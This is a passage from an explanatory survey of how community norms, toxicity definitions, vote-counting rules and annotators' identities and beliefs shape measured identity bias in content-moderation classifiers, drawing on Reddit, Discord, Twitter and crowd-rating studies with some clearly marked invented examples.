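| General forum | 35 | 30 | 65 | 10 | 15% |
| LGBTQ forum | 10 | 10 | 90 | 30 | 33% |

The false positive rate more than doubles, even though the classifier and the text are the same. Reweighting one set of comments to match the mix in the other can't help, because the mix is already identical.

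### Rules and removals on Reddit

Reddit is a convenient place to study how much norms differ because its many communities, called subreddits, have their own volunteer moderators but share one site-wide policy. In *Reddit Rules and Rulers*, Leibmann, Weld and colleagues (2025) collected 67,545 different rules from 5,225 subreddits and tracked how communities changed them over more than five years. Because rules change, labels that matched a subreddit's rules in 2017 may not match them now.

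Written rules are an incomplete guide, since many subreddits have none and moderators also enforce unwritten norms. In *The Internet's Hidden Rules*, Chandrasekharan, Samory and colleagues (2018) therefore studied 2.8 million comments that moderators removed from 100 large subreddits between May 2016 and March 2017. For each subreddit, they trained a classifier to tell removed comments from those that stayed up. They then ran all the removed comments through all 100 classifiers to estimate whether each subreddit's moderators would have removed a given comment if it had been posted there. Finally, they grouped subreddits whose classifiers tended to agree, and three annotators read samples of the comments to identify which norm each had broken.

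| Level | Comments examined | Norms found | Examples of what moderators remove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Macro (nearly all subreddits) | At least 96 of 100 classifiers predict removal | 8 | Misogynistic slurs, racist or homophobic hate speech, personal attacks, abuse of moderators |
| Meso (a group of subreddits) | Classifiers in the group predict removal and most others don't | 21 | Mockery of religion or nationality, hostility towards Muslims and immigrants, comments that only say thanks |
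| Micro (one subreddit) | Only that subreddit's classifier predicts removal | 15 | High-school science theories on r/askscience, arguing with the original poster on r/creepyPMs |

Hostility towards Muslims and immigrants appeared as a norm violation in only one group of subreddits, made up of r/videos, r/gifs and r/OldSchoolCool. Taken at face value, this means an anti-Muslim comment breaks the norms of r/gifs but not those of most large subreddits.

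That reading is probably too strong. The classifiers' average F1 score was 71.4%, on data where guessing would score about 50%, so many of their predictions about other subreddits must be wrong. They also learned only from what moderators had removed, so if nobody had posted a certain kind of comment on a subreddit, its classifier could not learn that the moderators would object. The example given for this norm, a complaint that a country has to import "rubbish" from other countries, contains no slur, so a simple classifier based on words and short phrases could easily miss it.

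A word-based classifier gives a comment a higher score for containing a slur, whoever wrote it. The method can therefore show that moderators nearly everywhere remove comments with slurs, but not whether some communities allow reclaimed slurs. r/BlackPeopleTwitter differed enough from the other 99 subreddits to form its own group, but its distinctive norms were against things like personal reactions and comments that merely agree, and had nothing to do with race or dialect.

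Removals are also a poor substitute for toxicity labels. Moderators delete harmless comments, such as thank-you notes, to keep discussions tidy, and they miss most of the abuse. *Measuring the Prevalence of Anti-Social Behavior in Online Communities* (2022) estimated that 6.25% of Reddit comments in 2016 broke norms against anti-social behaviour, and that moderators removed only one in twenty of these. If researchers treated every comment still online as harmless, even a perfect detector of these violations would appear to have a false positive rate of about 6%.

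This could easily look like identity bias. Moderators were most likely to remove pornography and bigotry, and least likely to remove politically inflammatory comments and a combined category of misogyny and vulgarity. Abuse of women would therefore stay up and count as harmless more often than racist abuse. A classifier that correctly flagged both would then appear to have a higher false positive rate on comments about women.

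### Telling a classifier where a comment was posted

If the right label depends on the community, a classifier should do better when it knows which community a comment comes from. Park, Mendelsohn and colleagues tested this in *Detecting Community Sensitive Norm Violations in Online Conversations* (2021), using 20,137 removed comments from 3,234 subreddits. A moderator had replied to each one with the number or exact text of the broken rule, so the reason for the removal was known. The team matched each removed comment with up to two comments that had stayed up under the same post.

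They sorted the rules into nine types, such as incivility, harassment, spam and formatting, and trained a BERT model to detect violations of each type. One version received only the comment as input, and another received the subreddit's name followed by the comment. Adding the name raised the F1 score for incivility by 8 points. Adding the earlier messages in the conversation made little difference for incivility or harassment, but it helped with formatting rules.

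Including the subreddit's name helped most with harassment, where the errors suggest that the model had learned which rule moderators would cite rather than which communities tolerate insults. The name corrected the labels of 154 comments that the model had wrongly classed as harassment, and 106 of them were incivility violations. One of these came from r/classicwow, a subreddit for a video game, where somebody had called another user a "stupid idiot". The comment was unacceptable under either label, but that subreddit has no separate harassment rule, so its moderators deal with harassment under their civility rule.

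So only some of the improvement can come from communities disagreeing about what is acceptable, and the published results don't show how much. A more direct test would be to have moderators from several subreddits judge the same comments.

Park and colleagues also found that Perspective API missed 42% of all violations, even after they tuned its threshold for each type of rule. Perspective performed better than this figure suggests, because only 55% of the removed comments broke rules on incivility or hate speech, and its designers never meant it to catch spam or badly formatted posts.

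### Drag queens on Twitter

Mock insults are the best-known case of harmless speech that looks like abuse. *Haute couture?* (2023) describes "reading", in which drag queens trade witty and often brutal mock insults. Reading is also a regular contest on the television show *RuPaul's Drag Race*. Linguists call this mock impoliteness, and some argue that it helps LGBTQ people cope with real hostility. Leiden University's *Why a drag queen is given less exposure than a white supremacist* (2020) raised the concern that automatic filters for insults and strong language would flag such speakers by accident.

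In *Fighting Hate Speech, Silencing Drag Queens?*, Dias Oliva, Antonialli and Gomes (2021) used Perspective to score the tweets of prominent American drag queens and compared them with tweets from other accounts, including those of white nationalists. Perspective rated many of the drag queens' accounts as more toxic than the white nationalists'. On reading the tweets, the researchers found that Perspective often did not account for what a conventionally offensive word meant between LGBTQ people.

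This comparison of whole accounts doesn't measure a false positive gap, because it combines two possible errors, scores that are too high for friendly insults and scores that are too low for politely worded racism. Fixing either one could reverse the ranking. An account's average score is also a poor guide to how many of its tweets a site would flag. If 100 tweets all score 0.3, a site with a threshold of 0.8 flags none of them. If 25 score 0.9 and 75 score 0.1, the average is still 0.3, but the site flags 25. Some of a drag queen's high-scoring tweets may also be real attacks rather than false positives.

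Because this bias is against comments written by a group, balancing identity terms in the training data would do little to reduce it.

The tweets all came from Twitter performers whose public persona often includes being rude. The same error should occur anywhere people trade mock insults, since the classifier receives the same words. The harm would depend on how common these insults are. On a news site where they are rare, they might add almost nothing to the false positive rate for LGBTQ commenters, whereas in a drag fan forum they could account for most of it.

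### The same community on two platforms

Subreddits differ in topic and membership as well as in norms, so it is hard to tell what causes a difference between them. Singh, Ghafouri and colleagues kept the topic roughly constant by studying 15 communities that had a subreddit and an official server on Discord, a group chat service, in *Differences in the Toxic Language of Cross-Platform Communities*. They collected comments from both platforms during 2022, split them into sentences and scored each sentence with Detoxify, an off-the-shelf toxicity classifier.

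In all 15 communities, a higher share of sentences was classified as hateful on Discord than on Reddit. The average was about 15% on Discord and 3% on Reddit. In the music community, it was 21% on Discord and 0.85% on Reddit. Stricter moderation on Reddit explains some of the gap, but probably not all. Even if every comment that Reddit's moderators deleted had been hateful, which is surely an overestimate, Discord would still have had the higher share in 10 of the 15 communities.

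Discord and Reddit sentences covered similar subjects in different styles. Discord sentences averaged 6.7 words, about half as many as on Reddit, and the toxic ones were more explicit. The examples of toxic Discord sentences include "my plushies stink" and "fuck indeed", neither of which seems likely to upset anyone. Singh and colleagues reported no human labels for the sentences, so it's unclear from their figures whether Discord is more abusive or whether it's just more casual and the classifier makes more mistakes there.

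For the same reason, the study doesn't measure identity bias, but one of its findings suggests where to look for it. Words for women were among those that distinguished toxic sentences on Discord from those on Reddit. The most common included "girl", "mom" and "women" as well as "bitch" and "whore". This could reflect real misogyny on Discord or a classifier that flags harmless chat about women, and only human labels could show which.

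Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) did collect human labels in *Shut Up and Let Me Enjoy My Otome*, a study of otome game fans on Reddit and on Weibo, a Chinese social network. Otome games are romance games aimed mainly at women. Two annotators, who had each played these games for more than six years, labelled 4,308 posts, including some from general gaming communities. The team then compared several classifiers. Recall is the share of toxic posts a classifier catches, and precision is the share of its flags that are correct.

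| Classifier | Recall, Weibo | Recall, Reddit | Precision, Weibo | Precision, Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (language model with instructions and examples) | 80% | 57% | 84% | 74% |
| GPT-4o mini (the same approach) | 72% | 78% | 79% | 78% |
| Perspective API | 58% | 39% | 37% | 25% |

The team chose the better model for each platform, DeepSeek-V3 for Weibo and GPT-4o mini for Reddit, which is why recall was similar (80% and 78%). If they had used DeepSeek-V3 on both, recall would have been 23 points lower on Reddit. These are older models, and current ones may perform better in both languages.

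The typical false positives differed too. On Weibo, the classifier mistook sarcastic complaints about game companies for abuse, such as a post that called a company by a rude nickname and thanked it for asking for more money. The Reddit classifier more often flagged swearing used for emphasis or as a joke, like "what the fuck was that ending". Two platforms can therefore have almost the same overall detection rate while different people have harmless posts removed. The platform, language and model all differed between the two cases, so any of them could be the cause.

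Local norms also affected the labels. The annotators counted demeaning remarks about fictional characters as toxic, partly because players who are attached to a character may take them personally. About a third of the toxic Reddit posts in the labelled sample were aimed at characters. On a political site, calling a fictional boyfriend a "disgusting creep" would hardly count as an attack. But when the team relabelled posts from 200 discussions with the whole conversation in view, the labels hardly changed. People who know a community well may not need much context beyond the post itself.

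Zhang and colleagues did not measure identity bias either. They recorded which group a post targeted only if the post was toxic. Comparing false positive rates between groups requires harmless posts that mention each group, which these labels do not identify.

### Local norms or a common minimum

The discussion so far might suggest that each community's members should decide which comments there are toxic, and that bias means departing from their judgement. The opposing view is that some minimum standard should apply everywhere, whatever a community's members think. Reddit already works partly this way, since its site-wide policies bind every subreddit and it has banned communities that broke them. *The Google Perspective API and minority discrimination* quotes the European Court of Human Rights' wording on hate speech, which covers "all forms of expression which spread, incite, promote,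 or justify hatred" based on intolerance. That wording makes no exception for communities whose members all agree with the hatred.

The case for a minimum standard is strongest where a community is hostile to the group being discussed. For example, a forum where most members dislike Muslims might contain 200 comments about Muslims, 100 of them abusive by a common standard. If a classifier flags 80 of the abusive comments and 10 of the other 100, its false positive rate is 10%. But suppose the forum's members object to only 20 of the comments, all of which the classifier flags. By their labels, it has also flagged 70 of 180 harmless comments, a false positive rate of 39%. A researcher who used the local labels would report a serious bias against comments that mention Muslims, and the obvious remedy, flagging fewer of those comments, would let more abuse of Muslims through.

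Local norms also don't reflect the views of people who have left. Chandrasekharan and colleagues note that people may leave a community after others violate its norms in ways that harm them. If insults have driven most Muslims off a forum, few of the remaining members will say in a survey that the insults bother them.

A common standard has its own difficulties, and the first is deciding what to prohibit. *Persistent interaction patterns across social media platforms and over time*, which compares conversations on several platforms, acknowledges that researchers have no agreed definition of toxic speech. Oh and Downey (2024), in *Does Algorithmic Content Moderation Promote Democratic Discourse?*, criticise toxicity classifiers from the standpoint of radical democracy, a school of political thought that treats open conflict as a normal part of politics. A rule against rudeness can restrict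 people with reason to be angry more than others. Building the standard from norms that moderators already share would also be risky, because it would catch the drag queen's joke more reliably than the white nationalist's essay. The norms that Chandrasekharan and colleagues found nearly everywhere mostly concern blunt abuse, while hostility to immigrants in plainer language appeared as a local concern.

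The two views conflict less than they seem to, because a common standard doesn't have to ban the same words everywhere. A standard that prohibits demeaning people for their religion or sexuality allows a friendly "bitch" between drag queens, though it takes local knowledge to recognize it as friendly. Flagging it is a mistake under both the common standard and the community's own, so a higher rate of such mistakes on one platform is fairly called bias. Members of the anti-Muslim forum, by contrast, understand what the comments mean and approve of them, so a high false positive rate measured against their labels reflects a disagreement about values.

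Researchers can separate these cases by having community members label the comments, having a second group label the same comments using a common written standard, and reporting a false positive gap for each set of labels. In the anti-Muslim forum, the two rates would be 39% and 10%, and the difference would come entirely from the labels. Almost every bias measurement on real comments described so far is a single figure based on whichever labels were available, which can't show this difference.

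## How definitions and labelling rules change the result

A common written standard only helps if researchers agree on what it should say, but some of the main datasets label toxicity while others label abuse, offence or hate. OLID, a set of tweets used in *Multilingual Offensive Language Identification* (2020), counts both targeted insults and swearing aimed at nobody as "offensive". Recent work still doesn't share one definition. *From Specialization to Generalization* (2026) defines toxic speech as text with vulgar or profane language, which need not be abusive or hateful.

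The table applies these definitions to an invented comment, "My gay brother is fucking hilarious". The answers are based on a literal reading of each definition, and real raters might be more lenient.

| Label | Key words of the definition | Does the comment qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic (Wikipedia, Jigsaw) | "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and "likely to make people leave a discussion" | No |
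| Abusive (Founta and colleagues) | "strongly impolite, rude or hurtful language using profanity", which can "show intense emotion" | Arguably yes |
| Hate speech (Davidson and colleagues) | Expresses hatred towards a group, or intends "to humiliate, or to insult" its members | No, though raters might choose "offensive" |
| Racist or sexist (Waseem and Hovy) | Uses a slur, or "attacks, seeks to silence, unjustifiably criticizes or misrepresents a minority" | No |
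| Offensive (OLID) | Targeted insult or threat, or "untargeted profanity" | Yes |
| Toxic (*From Specialization to Generalization*) | "vulgar or profane language" | Yes |

If a classifier flags this comment, the flag is correct under OLID's definition but a false positive under the Wikipedia definition, where it raises the false positive rate for comments that mention gay people. By contrast, "Women have no business commentating on football" is sexist by Waseem and Hovy's criteria, but it contains no swearing, so it is neither abusive by Founta and colleagues' definition nor toxic by the 2026 one.

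Raters also interpret definitions in their own way. Davidson and colleagues told their raters that an offensive word doesn't by itself make a tweet hate speech. The raters still tended to label racist and homophobic slurs as hate speech and sexist ones as merely offensive. If a study of these tweets counts only hate speech as toxic, a classifier that flags sexist abuse will appear to produce false positives, many of them on tweets about women.

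### Jigsaw's definition and its instructions

Under Jigsaw's published definition, a toxic comment must be rude, disrespectful or unreasonable, and must also be likely to make people leave the discussion. Staff at Google and Jigsaw were still using it in 2022, when *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (Goyal, Kivlichan and colleagues, 2022) examined how raters' identities affect their labels. But *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) points out that Jigsaw's annotation scheme accepted either condition alone.

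Suppose raters consider 150 of 1,000 comments rude and 100 likely to drive people away, and 60 comments are in both groups. Only those 60 are toxic under the published definition, which requires both properties, while 190 are toxic under the annotation scheme, which requires at least one.

Of the 130 extra comments, 90 are rude but drive nobody away. They could include swearing among friends, and drag queens' mock insults if raters take them literally. Flags on such comments would be correct according to Jigsaw's own labels but false positives according to the published definition. The other 40 comments may drive people away without being rude. They might include a victim's graphic account of a homophobic assault, and labelling it toxic would train the classifier to flag harmless comments about gay people.

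The number of labels affected depends on how often a comment meets one condition but not the other, which may be fairly often. Hartmann and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which removing toxic content from social media feeds reduced the time people spent on them. This suggests that rudeness keeps some readers engaged, although spending time on a feed isn't the same as staying in a discussion.

### From votes to labels

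If 4 of 10 raters call a comment toxic, it is non-toxic under majority rule and toxic under a rule that requires only 30% of the votes. The Wikipedia toxicity labels usually follow the majority. Civil Comments gives only the share of raters who found each comment toxic, so each researcher has to choose a cut-off.

The labelling rule matters most when raters disagree. In the Davidson dataset, a majority of raters labelled about 5% of tweets as hate speech, but raters were unanimous on only 1.3%. A majority labelled 76% of tweets as offensive, and raters were unanimous on 53%. In the dataset by Founta and colleagues, the winning label received only two of the five votes in about 7.5% of cases.

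The number of raters per comment also affects the labels. If 20% of potential raters would call a comment toxic, it has about a 10% chance of being labelled toxic by a majority of three randomly chosen raters, and a 0.6% chance with ten. A dataset with few raters per comment will therefore contain more accidental toxic labels than one with many, even if both use the same definition and annotator pool.

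These rules can create or remove a false positive gap when raters disagree more about comments that mention a group. In this invented example, a classifier treats equally disputed comments alike, whether or not they mention the group:

| | Comments that mention the group | Other comments |
|---|---|---|
| No raters object; classifier flags 2% | 600 | 850 |
| 4 in 10 raters object; classifier flags 50% | 300 | 50 |
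| 9 in 10 raters object; classifier flags 95% | 100 | 100 |
| **False positive rate, majority rule** | **18%** | **5%** |
| **False positive rate, 30% cut-off** | **2%** | **2%** |
| **Toxic comments missed, majority rule** | **5%** | **5%** |
| **Toxic comments missed, 30% cut-off** | **39%** | **20%** |

Majority rule labels the disputed comments non-toxic, and the false positive gap is 13 percentage points. The 30% cut-off labels them toxic and the gap disappears, but the classifier then misses a much larger share of toxic comments about the group. The same classifier can appear to flag too many or too few of these comments, depending on how researchers count the votes. Reporting both error rates at several cut-offs would reveal this.

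Goyal and colleagues found that raters' own identities affected how they labelled comments related to those identities, so annotators from different groups may well disagree about such comments.

A cut-off for raters' votes also differs from a threshold for a classifier's scores. According to Hartmann and colleagues, Jigsaw normalised Perspective API scores against a dataset that was half toxic, and the scores don't correspond to rater agreement. A score of 0.4, for example, doesn't mean that 4 in 10 raters would object.

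### Merging categories

To compare datasets, researchers often reduce their labels to two classes, harmful and harmless. Zhao, Zhang and Hopfgartner (2021) did this in *SS-BERT*, a study of identity-term bias on four datasets. Their "toxic" class included hate speech from Stormfront, racist and sexist tweets from one Twitter dataset, and abusive and hateful tweets from another. It also included any Wikipedia comment with at least one of six labels, such as "obscene" or "threat". A false positive therefore means something different in each dataset. For example, an obscene joke that insults nobody could be labelled toxic in the Wikipedia dataset but non-toxic in the Stormfront one.

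*Translate, then Detect* (2025), a Meta study of toxicity detection across languages, also combined toxicity and hate speech datasets. It argued that most datasets use the terms almost interchangeably and that the distinction should make little difference to its findings. That may be reasonable for comparing translation methods, but it's risky for measuring bias, because the definitions differ on comments such as jokes, reclaimed slurs and swearing.

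There is some evidence that certain labels can be merged safely. Founta and colleagues had 10 to 20 crowd workers label each of 88 inappropriate tweets. Votes for "offensive" and "abusive" were correlated, while "hateful" had no significant correlation with any other label. The team merged "offensive", "abusive" and "aggressive" into one category and got similar results whichever of the three words they used as its name. The sample was tiny, but the results suggest that crowd workers treat those three words as near-synonyms and "hateful" as something different.

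Spam is the oddest label to merge into the harmful class. In the full Founta dataset, about 11% of votes were for "abusive", 7.5% for "hateful" and 22.5% for "spam", so counting spam as harmful would raise the harmful share of votes from 18.5% to 41%. It could also affect identity-term bias, because the definition of spam includes adverts for adult products, and pornographic adverts often name groups such as lesbians. Suppose that, of 100 tweets containing the word "lesbian", 60 are ordinary tweets and 40 are pornographic adverts, and a classifier flags 6 of the ordinary tweets and 20 of the adverts. Counting the adverts as harmful instead of harmless would lower the false positive rate for these tweets from 26% (26 of 100) to 10% (6 of 60).

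| Treatment of spam | Harmless tweets with the word | Flagged, of these | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 60 | 6 | 10% |
| Left out | 60 | 6 | 10% |
| Harmless | 100 | 26 | 26% |

The first two treatments give the same rate for this classifier, but training with them would produce different classifiers. If spam counts as harmful, a model trained on the adverts learns to treat "lesbian" as a sign of harm. Zhao and colleagues left spam out because it isn't hateful or abusive speech, and that seems the best choice for studying bias. Anyone running a site that receives a lot of spam would still need to know how the classifier handles it.

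A tweet's final label can also depend on whether researchers merge categories before or after choosing the label with the most votes. Suppose a tweet gets two votes for "normal" and one each for "abusive", "hateful" and "spam". If researchers choose the label before merging, the tweet counts as harmless. If they first merge the other three categories into "harmful", it counts as harmful by three votes to two.

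Studies that merge the same labels may still end up with different data. With spam excluded, 13% of the tweets in Zhao and colleagues' version of the Founta dataset were toxic, compared with 37% by the counts in *On Cross-Dataset Generalization in Automatic Detection of Online Abuse* (Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko, 2020). Zhao and colleagues could retrieve only 50,425 tweets because users or Twitter had deleted the rest. Abusive tweets are presumably more likely to be deleted, which may explain much of the difference.

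### Does a classifier trained on one definition work on another?

Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko trained a BERT classifier on the Wikipedia toxicity comments and tested it on tweets from the Founta dataset and the Waseem and Hovy dataset. The harmful tweets had four kinds of label, and the harmless ones were those that Founta's raters had labelled normal.

The overall F1 score was 0.90, but 72% of the harmful test tweets were in the "abusive" category, where the classifier did best. It did far worse on the narrower categories.

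To see how much of this was due to topic, the team used software to sort the Wikipedia comments into 20 topics by vocabulary. They grouped these into general conversation, topics associated with offence (such as religion, nationality and profanity), and Wikipedia business (such as editing and copyright). Wikipedia business made up 54% of the training comments. The table gives the share of tweets that the classifier labelled correctly before and after the team removed the harmless comments about Wikipedia business from its training data.

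| Tweets | All topics | Topics associated with offence only | All topics, after the removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abusive | 94% | 96% | 96% |
| Hateful | 62% | 62% | 67% |
| Racist | 35% | 36% | 40% |
| Sexist | 26% | 26% | 30% |
| Normal | 96% | 97% | 97% |

Removing more than half of the harmless training comments improved every result, but only by 1 to 5 percentage points, and the classifier still missed 70% of sexist tweets. The large differences in the first column are nearly the same in the second, which compares tweets on broadly similar topics. This suggests that definition matters more than topic. Founta and colleagues' "abusive" is a broad category much like Wikipedia's "toxic", while "racist" and "sexist" cover many comments that aren't rude in the ordinary sense.

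The experiment can't measure what percentage of the failure comes from each cause, though. The topic groups are broad, and a classifier may have been trained on plenty of abuse about religion but none about women in sport. The classifier also caught every sexist and racist tweet in the profanity topic, so some of its failures may occur because abuse is harder to detect without swear words, whatever the definition.

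The team also tested two simpler explanations. Increasing the proportion of toxic comments in training helped the classifier catch more abuse but also made it flag more harmless tweets. Tripling a balanced training set from 10,000 to 30,000 comments made no difference on average.

Fortuna, Soler-Company and Wanner reached a similar conclusion about broad and narrow labels in 2021. They trained four types of model, including BERT and an older, simpler method called a support vector machine, and tested them within and across several datasets. Yin and Zubiaga report in their 2021 review, *Towards generalisable hate speech detection*, that the models transferred best for general labels such as "toxic", "offensive" and "abusive", and less well for specific kinds of hate speech. BERT and its relative ALBERT tended to transfer best. The kind of label, the choice of model and the model's accuracy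 on the dataset it was trained on mattered most, while the amount of training data mattered less.

Datasets can also be incompatible even when their labels have the same name. In an earlier study, Fortuna and colleagues represented each label by the average of the word vectors in its posts. Davidson's "hate speech" was close to Wikipedia's "identity hate" but very different from Waseem and Hovy's "racism" and "sexism". But these averages reflect the posts' topics as well as the label's definition. If one dataset has many tweets about football and another has many rap lyrics, their labels will look different even if the raters followed identical instructions.

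Yin and Zubiaga also describe a four-dataset experiment in which BERT's F1 scores fell by 2 to 30 points on a new dataset. BERT transferred well between some of the datasets, including Founta and OLID, which both use broad definitions. Teixeira Fortuna's doctoral thesis, *Re-thinking large scale hate speech identification* (2023), argues that the problem goes deeper than inconsistent labels, because hate speech depends so much on context that standard benchmarks and measures of rater agreement are poorly suited to it.

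These experiments used older models that learned a definition only from labelled examples. Current language models can also take a written definition in their instructions, so they should handle a change of definition more easily. But a model won't learn from the written definition that a particular group of raters treated sexist slurs as merely offensive.

### What these experiments can say about bias

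The experiments by Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko and by Fortuna and colleagues measure whether accuracy transfers, not whether identity bias does. The Wikipedia classifier labelled 96% of normal tweets as non-toxic, but this figure doesn't show whether the normal tweets it wrongly flagged were mostly about Muslims or spread evenly across groups.

Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko's breakdown of normal tweets by topic is the closest thing to a bias result. The false positive rate was 5% for general conversation and 3% for topics associated with offence. The lower rate for the second group does not rule out identity-term bias, because that group included profanity, football and quarrels between Wikipedia editors as well as religion and nationality, and a tweet that mentions gay people could fall under any topic. The classifier flagged about three-quarters of the normal tweets in the profanity topic,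 although there were only around 50 of them.

The low catch rates for racist and sexist tweets suggest that a general toxicity classifier can miss a lot of abuse aimed at groups, but it may still flag harmless comments about the same groups. For example, a classifier that relies on individual words could miss a politely worded attack on Muslims and flag a harmless tweet that contains "Muslim".

When a classifier's accuracy transfers poorly, there is still reason to distrust a false positive gap measured on another dataset, because a new definition changes which comments count as harmless. Comparing bias between platforms requires the same definition and vote rule on both, which usually means relabelling at least one set of comments. In a doctoral thesis, Korre re-annotated existing datasets to study how definitions of hate speech, toxicity and abusive language affect the labels. Researchers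 could add identity tags to the same design to measure how much of a false positive gap comes from the definition alone.

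## How the people who label comments change the result

Two datasets that use the same definition and vote rule can still have different labels because different people labelled them. Nearly half of the crowd workers who labelled the Founta tweets were from Venezuela, while Waseem and Hovy labelled their tweets themselves. An apparent difference in bias between two platforms may therefore come from using different raters.

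### From individual votes to a classifier's errors

The makeup of an annotator pool affects a classifier because each label combines the raters' judgments. Suppose 70% of white raters would call a certain kind of joke toxic, and no Black raters would. In a pool that is 13% Black and 87% white, 61% of raters would object, so most of these jokes would be labeled toxic. In an evenly split pool, only 35% would object, so most would be labeled non-toxic. A classifier trained on the first pool's labels would learn to flag the jokes. It couldn't learn that every Black rater disagreed, because the labels show only the pool's combined judgment.

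Raters also decide which of a classifier's flags count as mistakes. In this invented example, two pools label the same 100 comments that mention gay people:

| Type of comment | Number | Flagged | Straight raters' label | LGBTQ raters' label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outright insults | 8 | 8 | Toxic | Toxic |
| Jokes between gay friends | 12 | 12 | Toxic | Non-toxic |
| Polite condemnations of homosexuality | 12 | 0 | Non-toxic | Toxic |
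| Everything else | 68 | 4 | Non-toxic | Non-toxic |
| **False positive rate** | | | **5%** (4/80) | **20%** (16/80) |

Suppose both pools agree about comments on other subjects, where the false positive rate is 10%. The false positive gap is −5 points by the straight raters' labels, so the classifier seems less likely to wrongly flag comments about gay people than other comments. The gap is +10 points by the LGBTQ raters' labels. Each pool labels 20 of the 100 comments toxic, so a researcher who compared only those totals would find no difference between the pools.

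### The same comments with different raters

In *Like trainer, like bot?*, Binns, Veale and colleagues (2017) compared men's and women's labels on 100,000 Wikipedia comments. Ten crowd workers had rated each comment on a five-point scale. For each comment, the team drew ten ratings at random, with repeats allowed, from the men, the women or a mix of both. They repeated this to make ten training sets of each kind and trained a simple word-based classifier on each set.

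| Trained on | Toxic comments caught, women's labels | Toxic comments caught, men's labels | False positive rate, women's labels | False positive rate, men's labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women's labels | 42.7% | 46.7% | 2.7% | 2.6% |
| Men's labels | 42.0% | 46.4% | 2.5% | 2.2% |

The catch rate changed by about four points depending on who labelled the test comments, and by less than one point depending on who labelled the training comments. The paper describes the classifiers as producing more false positives on women's labels, but that difference is at most 0.3 points, smaller than the difference in toxic comments missed.

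Even the four points may have little to do with gender. Only 29% of the raters were women, so a typical comment had about three of them. Drawing ten ratings from three people counts the same opinions several times, which makes the women's labels noisier and harder to predict. Women also agreed with each other slightly less than men did. The word "gay" was among the 50 terms with the highest average weight across the men's and women's classifiers, so there is no sign that choosing raters by gender would have removed that bias.

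Goyal and colleagues instead recruited three pools of US raters by identity, one of African American raters, one of LGBTQ raters and a control pool of people who were neither. Each pool gave five ratings to each of 25,500 Civil Comments. The team selected the comments so that a third mentioned African Americans, a third mentioned LGBTQ people and a third mentioned neither. The table shows each pool's odds of applying a label relative to the control pool's.

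| Label | African American raters | LGBTQ raters |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic | 1.01 (not significant) | 1.04 |
| Identity attack | 1.06 | 1.10 |
| Insult | 0.94 | 1.08 |
| Profanity | 1.05 | 1.04 |
| Threat | 1.40 | 1.22 |

Most of these differences are tiny. The threat ratios are larger, but the pools disagreed strongly about threats on fewer than 1% of comments.

As in the invented example, the pools had similar average ratings but disagreed in both directions on individual comments. On about 12% of comments, a pool's mean toxicity rating differed from the control pool's by at least one point on a four-point scale. All the LGBTQ raters, but none of the control raters, found a comment calling homosexuality a deviation from normal behaviour toxic. Four of the five control raters, but none of the LGBTQ raters, objected to a sarcastic comment about Christians who reject their gay neighbours.

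Chance must account for part of that 12%. If individual ratings of a comment have a standard deviation of one point, the average ratings from two random groups of five raters will differ by at least a point about 11% of the time. Splitting the control pool at random and comparing the halves would show how much the raters' identity adds beyond chance.

Goyal and colleagues also trained a BERT model on each pool's ratings and measured identity-term bias with template sentences. The control model had low BPSN AUCs for "gay", "queer", "homosexual" and "muslim" because it often rated harmless sentences containing these words as more toxic than abusive sentences without them. The model trained on LGBTQ raters' labels did better on all four, though only slightly on "gay". The model trained on African American raters' labels did better on "muslim" but worse on "gay" and "queer". So using raters from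 one minority doesn't necessarily reduce bias against another. Each pool had only one model, so some of these differences could be due to chance in training.

On the ordinary Civil Comments test set, the LGBTQ model had an AUC of 0.87, compared with 0.90 for the control model. But general crowd workers labeled that test set, so some of the LGBTQ model's apparent errors may be predictions that matched LGBTQ raters' judgments but not the crowd workers' labels.

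### Raters' beliefs

Raters' beliefs may matter more than their identity. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) had 641 US raters judge the same 15 posts. Five posts were racist towards Black people, five were in African American English and five contained swearing. The raters then answered questions about their attitudes.

The best predictor of how offensive raters found the racist posts was a scale of racist beliefs, such as denying that racial inequality exists. The correlation was −0.51, so the scale accounts for about 26% of the variation between raters. The correlation was −0.37 for conservative politics and +0.45 for the belief that hate speech does harm. Race accounts for only about 1% of the variation. Black raters gave the posts an average offensiveness of 3.85 on a five-point scale, and white raters gave them 3.59. The two groups did not differ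 significantly in how racist they found the posts.

The 26% is probably somewhat inflated because the questionnaire and the posts overlap. One of the five posts says that anti-Black racism isn't a big deal, and people who deny racial inequality are unlikely to be offended by a post they agree with. But a second study, in which 173 raters judged 571 posts, found an association in the same direction.

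Conservative raters and those who scored higher on racist beliefs were also more likely to rate posts in AAE as toxic. A pool with many such raters would give racist posts lower toxicity labels and harmless AAE posts higher ones. Instructions can matter too. In a 2019 experiment by Sap and other researchers, drawing raters' attention to dialect changed how they judged tweets in AAE.

Sap and colleagues also found that Perspective API's scores for racist posts were closer to the ratings from annotators who scored high on racist beliefs.

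### 17,280 raters on three platforms

For *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021), Kumar, Kelley and colleagues asked 17,280 US crowd workers to rate 20 comments each from a collection of 107,620. About 67% of the comments came from Twitter, 18% from 4chan (an anonymous message board) and 15% from Reddit. Five people rated each comment, and all five gave the same rating for only 15% of comments.

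The table shows how each trait changed the odds that a person would rate a random comment from the collection as at least moderately toxic, with the other traits held constant.

| Rater | Compared with | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Religion very important | Religion not important | 1.84 |
| LGBTQ | Not LGBTQ | 1.64 |
| Has been a target of toxic content | Has not | 1.48 |
| Parent | Not a parent | 1.33 |
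| Aged 18–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.24 |
| Racial or ethnic minority | Non-minority | 1.13 |
| Conservative | Liberal | 1.02 (not significant) |
| Woman | Man | 0.95 (not significant) |
| Has witnessed toxic content | Has not | 0.78 |

Two of these results seem to conflict with the earlier studies. Conservatives and liberals were about equally likely to call a comment toxic here, and independents were only slightly less likely, whereas politics made a large difference among Sap and colleagues' raters. But their conservative raters rated racist posts as less toxic and posts with AAE or swearing as more toxic, and those differences could cancel out in a mixed set of comments.

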